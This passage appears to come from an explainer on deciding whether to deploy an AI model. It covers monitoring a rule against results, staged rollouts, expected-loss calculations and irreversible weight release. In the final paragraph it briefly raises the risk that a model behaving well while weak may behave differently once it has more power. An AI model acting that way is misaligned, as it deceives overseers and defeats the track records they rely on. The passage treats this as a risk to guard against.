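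Someone has to keep comparing a rule with results while it is in use, and it helps to decide beforehand what would count as failure. For example, a developer could stop relying on a rule when two results in a row fall outside its 80% ranges. If the ranges are accurate and the errors are independent, any given pair of results has only a 4% chance of doing this. But monitoring prevents harm only if the warning comes before the harm, and a benchmark that reveals a change months later may be too slow.

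Starting with a reversible step can change whether a check is worth its price. Suppose the developer in the release case first offers the model to 1% of customers, and the possible loss shrinks in proportion, to $10 million. At a 2% chance of failure, the expected loss is $200,000, less than the $2 million price of the check, so the developer could reasonably take this step relying on the rule alone. The step would also start a new track record under the conditions that matter. If 3,000 independent uses passed without a serious failure, the upper limit on the rate of serious failures would be about 0.1% per use, for customers and tasks like those in the trial.

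This works only if harm grows with the number of users and can be detected quickly. A single malicious customer might do most of the damage, and a model that behaves well while it has little power may stop doing so when it has more. Some steps can't be taken gradually. A company that publishes a model's parameters can't get them back from people who have copied them, so the full billion dollars is at risk from the first day.
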